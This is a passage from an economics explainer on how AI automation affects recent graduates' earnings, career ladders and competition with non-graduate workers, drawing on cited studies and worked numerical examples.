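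Graduates from the most exposed majors seem to be doing something similar. According to the Census study Hill quotes, their losses shrink as they get further from graduation, and classes that entered the job market after ChatGPT change jobs more often. The graduates had not fully recovered by the end of the data, which cover only the first few years.

Ignoring raises, a 13 percent loss on a $60,000 salary would cost a graduate $42,900 over ten years if it faded steadily to nothing, or $78,000 if it did not fade at all. Recession graduates recovered partly because employers started hiring again. Graduates whose jobs software has taken over may have to wait for different jobs to appear, so some of them could lose the full $78,000.

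Underemployment figures look even more discouraging but are harder to interpret. In the study by the Strada Education Foundation and the Burning Glass Institute described earlier, 73 percent of graduates who began in a job that did not need their degree were still in one ten years later. Some of them would have ended up in such jobs even after a better start, because employers had reasons not to hire them for jobs that needed a degree or because they liked the work. The recession studies suggest that the first job itself does lasting harm, though much less than one would infer from the 73 percent figure.

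### When the first job is also training

A junior office job also teaches skills that people need for the next one. Financial analysts, for example, often become financial managers, whose work is less exposed to AI because it involves more judgement and dealing with people. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) models a labour market in which young workers choose a first occupation partly for what it will teach them. The paper uses LinkedIn profiles to estimate how far experience in each occupation prepares people for others.

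In the model, automating one occupation can lead employers to automate more of the work further up the career ladder. One way this could happen is through a shortage of trained people. Suppose companies need 100 new financial managers a year and have always promoted analysts. If automation leads them to hire half as many analysts, in a few years they have only 50 candidates, and managers' pay rises from $150,000 to $180,000. Software that does much of a manager's work for $160,000 a year was too expensive before but now saves money, even though the technology hasn't changed and the manager's job was never among those exposed to automation.

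Young people can also respond by choosing other careers. In Gaur's model this spreads the effects, so pay in exposed occupations falls less relative to pay elsewhere. Students have begun to make this choice. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* (Gioino, 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science was 8.4 percent lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier. But hiring had dropped within months of ChatGPT's release, and the response took about three years, too late for the classes of 2023 to 2026.

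Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) reach a less settled answer in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, which models workers who learn from the tasks they do and later become managers. In the model, the same economy can end up in either of two stable states, one where people learn a lot at work and one where they learn little. Cheaper technology makes people better off in the first state and worse off in the second. Nobody yet has the data to tell which state describes office work.

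The closest evidence of broken career ladders comes from research on factory robots. In the résumé study by Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, layoffs alone could not explain the lost earnings. UCLA Anderson Review reports that in areas with a lot of manufacturing, moves into higher-paid jobs became 6.3 percent less common and moves into lower-paid ones 10.2 percent more common. Workers missed out on the mid-level jobs that had once led to good ones. To reach some of those good jobs, Schubert explains, "you normally have to get some medium-paying jobs first."

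### When graduates move down

When a graduate takes a shop or office job, someone else misses out on it. In *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) argue that this has already happened once on a national scale. Demand for skilled mental work grew for decades, then began to fall around 2000, when the technology boom ended, while the number of graduates kept rising. Graduates moved into jobs that less-educated workers had done, and those workers moved into still lower-level jobs or stopped working. The effect became more obvious after the 2008 financial crisis.

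Their explanation is that much skilled work builds lasting things, such as a company's computer systems, that afterwards need only upkeep. Suppose firms have 100 units of such systems and must replace a tenth each year, which takes 10 units of skilled work. A new technology then makes them want 200 units, and they add 20 a year for five years. In the fifth year they need 38 units of work, 20 for new systems and 18 for upkeep. In the sixth year they stop adding systems and need only 20 units for upkeep. Demand for skilled workers almost halves, although the technology is a success and firms have twice as many systems as before. The end of the pandemic's software boom could have reduced demand for young programmers in the same way, even without AI.

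A simplified example of one town shows how a loss of professional jobs also affects workers without degrees. Each year, 150 graduates and 250 people without degrees look for work. Professional jobs pay $65,000, office jobs $48,000 and shop jobs $34,000. Employers prefer graduates, and there are always enough shop jobs. Professional openings then fall from 100 to 80 a year, while office openings stay at 200 and nothing else changes.

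| Where the new workers go | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates in professional jobs | 100 | 80 |
| Graduates in office jobs | 50 | 70 |
| Non-graduates in office jobs | 150 | 130 |
| Non-graduates in shop jobs | 100 | 120 |

Employers have dismissed nobody, and every graduate has a job. But 20 graduates earn $17,000 less than they would have, and 20 people without degrees earn $14,000 less. The people without degrees bear 45 percent of the total loss, although none of them would have applied for the jobs that disappeared. A study of displaced workers would not count any of these 40 people, and the graduate unemployment rate would not change.

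### Objections to the downward push

One weakness of the argument is that it starts from 2000. Recent graduates' underemployment fell well below its usual level only in the late 1990s, as described earlier, so almost any comparison with 2000 will make later years look worse. More recent figures do not show a steady worsening. According to EPI, the share of recent graduates in jobs that do not need a degree has risen slightly in the past three years, but it is lower than it was for people who graduated after the 2007 to 2009 recession, and lower than in 2017.

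Graduates may also have moved down because there were more of them. If the number of graduates grows faster than the number of professional jobs, some will end up as secretaries even while demand for skill is rising. Beaudry and colleagues' explanation depends on demand having fallen, and the movement of graduates into lower-level jobs cannot establish that by itself. The reason makes little difference to the people who lose office jobs to graduates, but it matters for predicting what happens next, since a falling birth rate or falling enrolment would solve the problem only if it were caused by an oversupply of graduates.

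The college wage premium compares graduates with everyone else, so it can stay level or even rise while graduates move down, if the people below them fall further. In the example above, both groups lose. The premium's rise until 2015 is therefore weaker evidence against this account than it may look. Other forces also hurt workers without degrees after 2000, including the loss of factory jobs to imports, so competition from graduates cannot explain all of their losses.

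There is little direct evidence that graduates have displaced other workers since ChatGPT's release. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no sign of young graduates working outside their field, which is hard to reconcile with the shift towards restaurants and retail that the Census study found. The Census study deserves more weight because it used earnings records for each major, but its result is for the most exposed tenth of majors and may not hold for graduates in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that in occupations with few graduates, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs extends to workers aged up to 30. Competition from graduates could explain this, but so could AI doing call-centre and office work directly.

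### A worse fallback for people who kept their jobs

The competition also affects people who already have jobs. Suppose a secretary without a degree, earning $48,000 in the same town, loses her job when her employer closes. Before the change, 60 percent of people like her found office jobs (150 of 250), compared with 52 percent afterwards. If software then removes 60 of the 200 office openings, graduates still take 70 of the remaining 140, and only 28 percent of non-graduates find one. Her replacement-level job is then a shop job at $34,000.

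A worker's pay can fall even if she never has to take her fallback job. Under the bargaining formula given earlier, with the gains split equally, a $14,000 fall in her fallback pay would lower her pay by $7,000. Her employer can also now replace her with a graduate who would once have turned the job down, which weakens her position further even if the employer buys no software.

So far, there are at most faint signs of this in pay. Among people who stayed with the same employer in ADP's records, real base pay has grown more slowly in exposed jobs, for both older and younger workers, but the differences are small. Starting pay for young recruits has no clear link with exposure. Employers rarely cut wages quickly, and base pay leaves out bonuses and overtime, so an effect on pay could take longer to appear than the effect on hiring. There are also still few graduates who would apply for the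 secretary's job, because most of those who have missed out on exposed work since 2022 come from a small group of majors.
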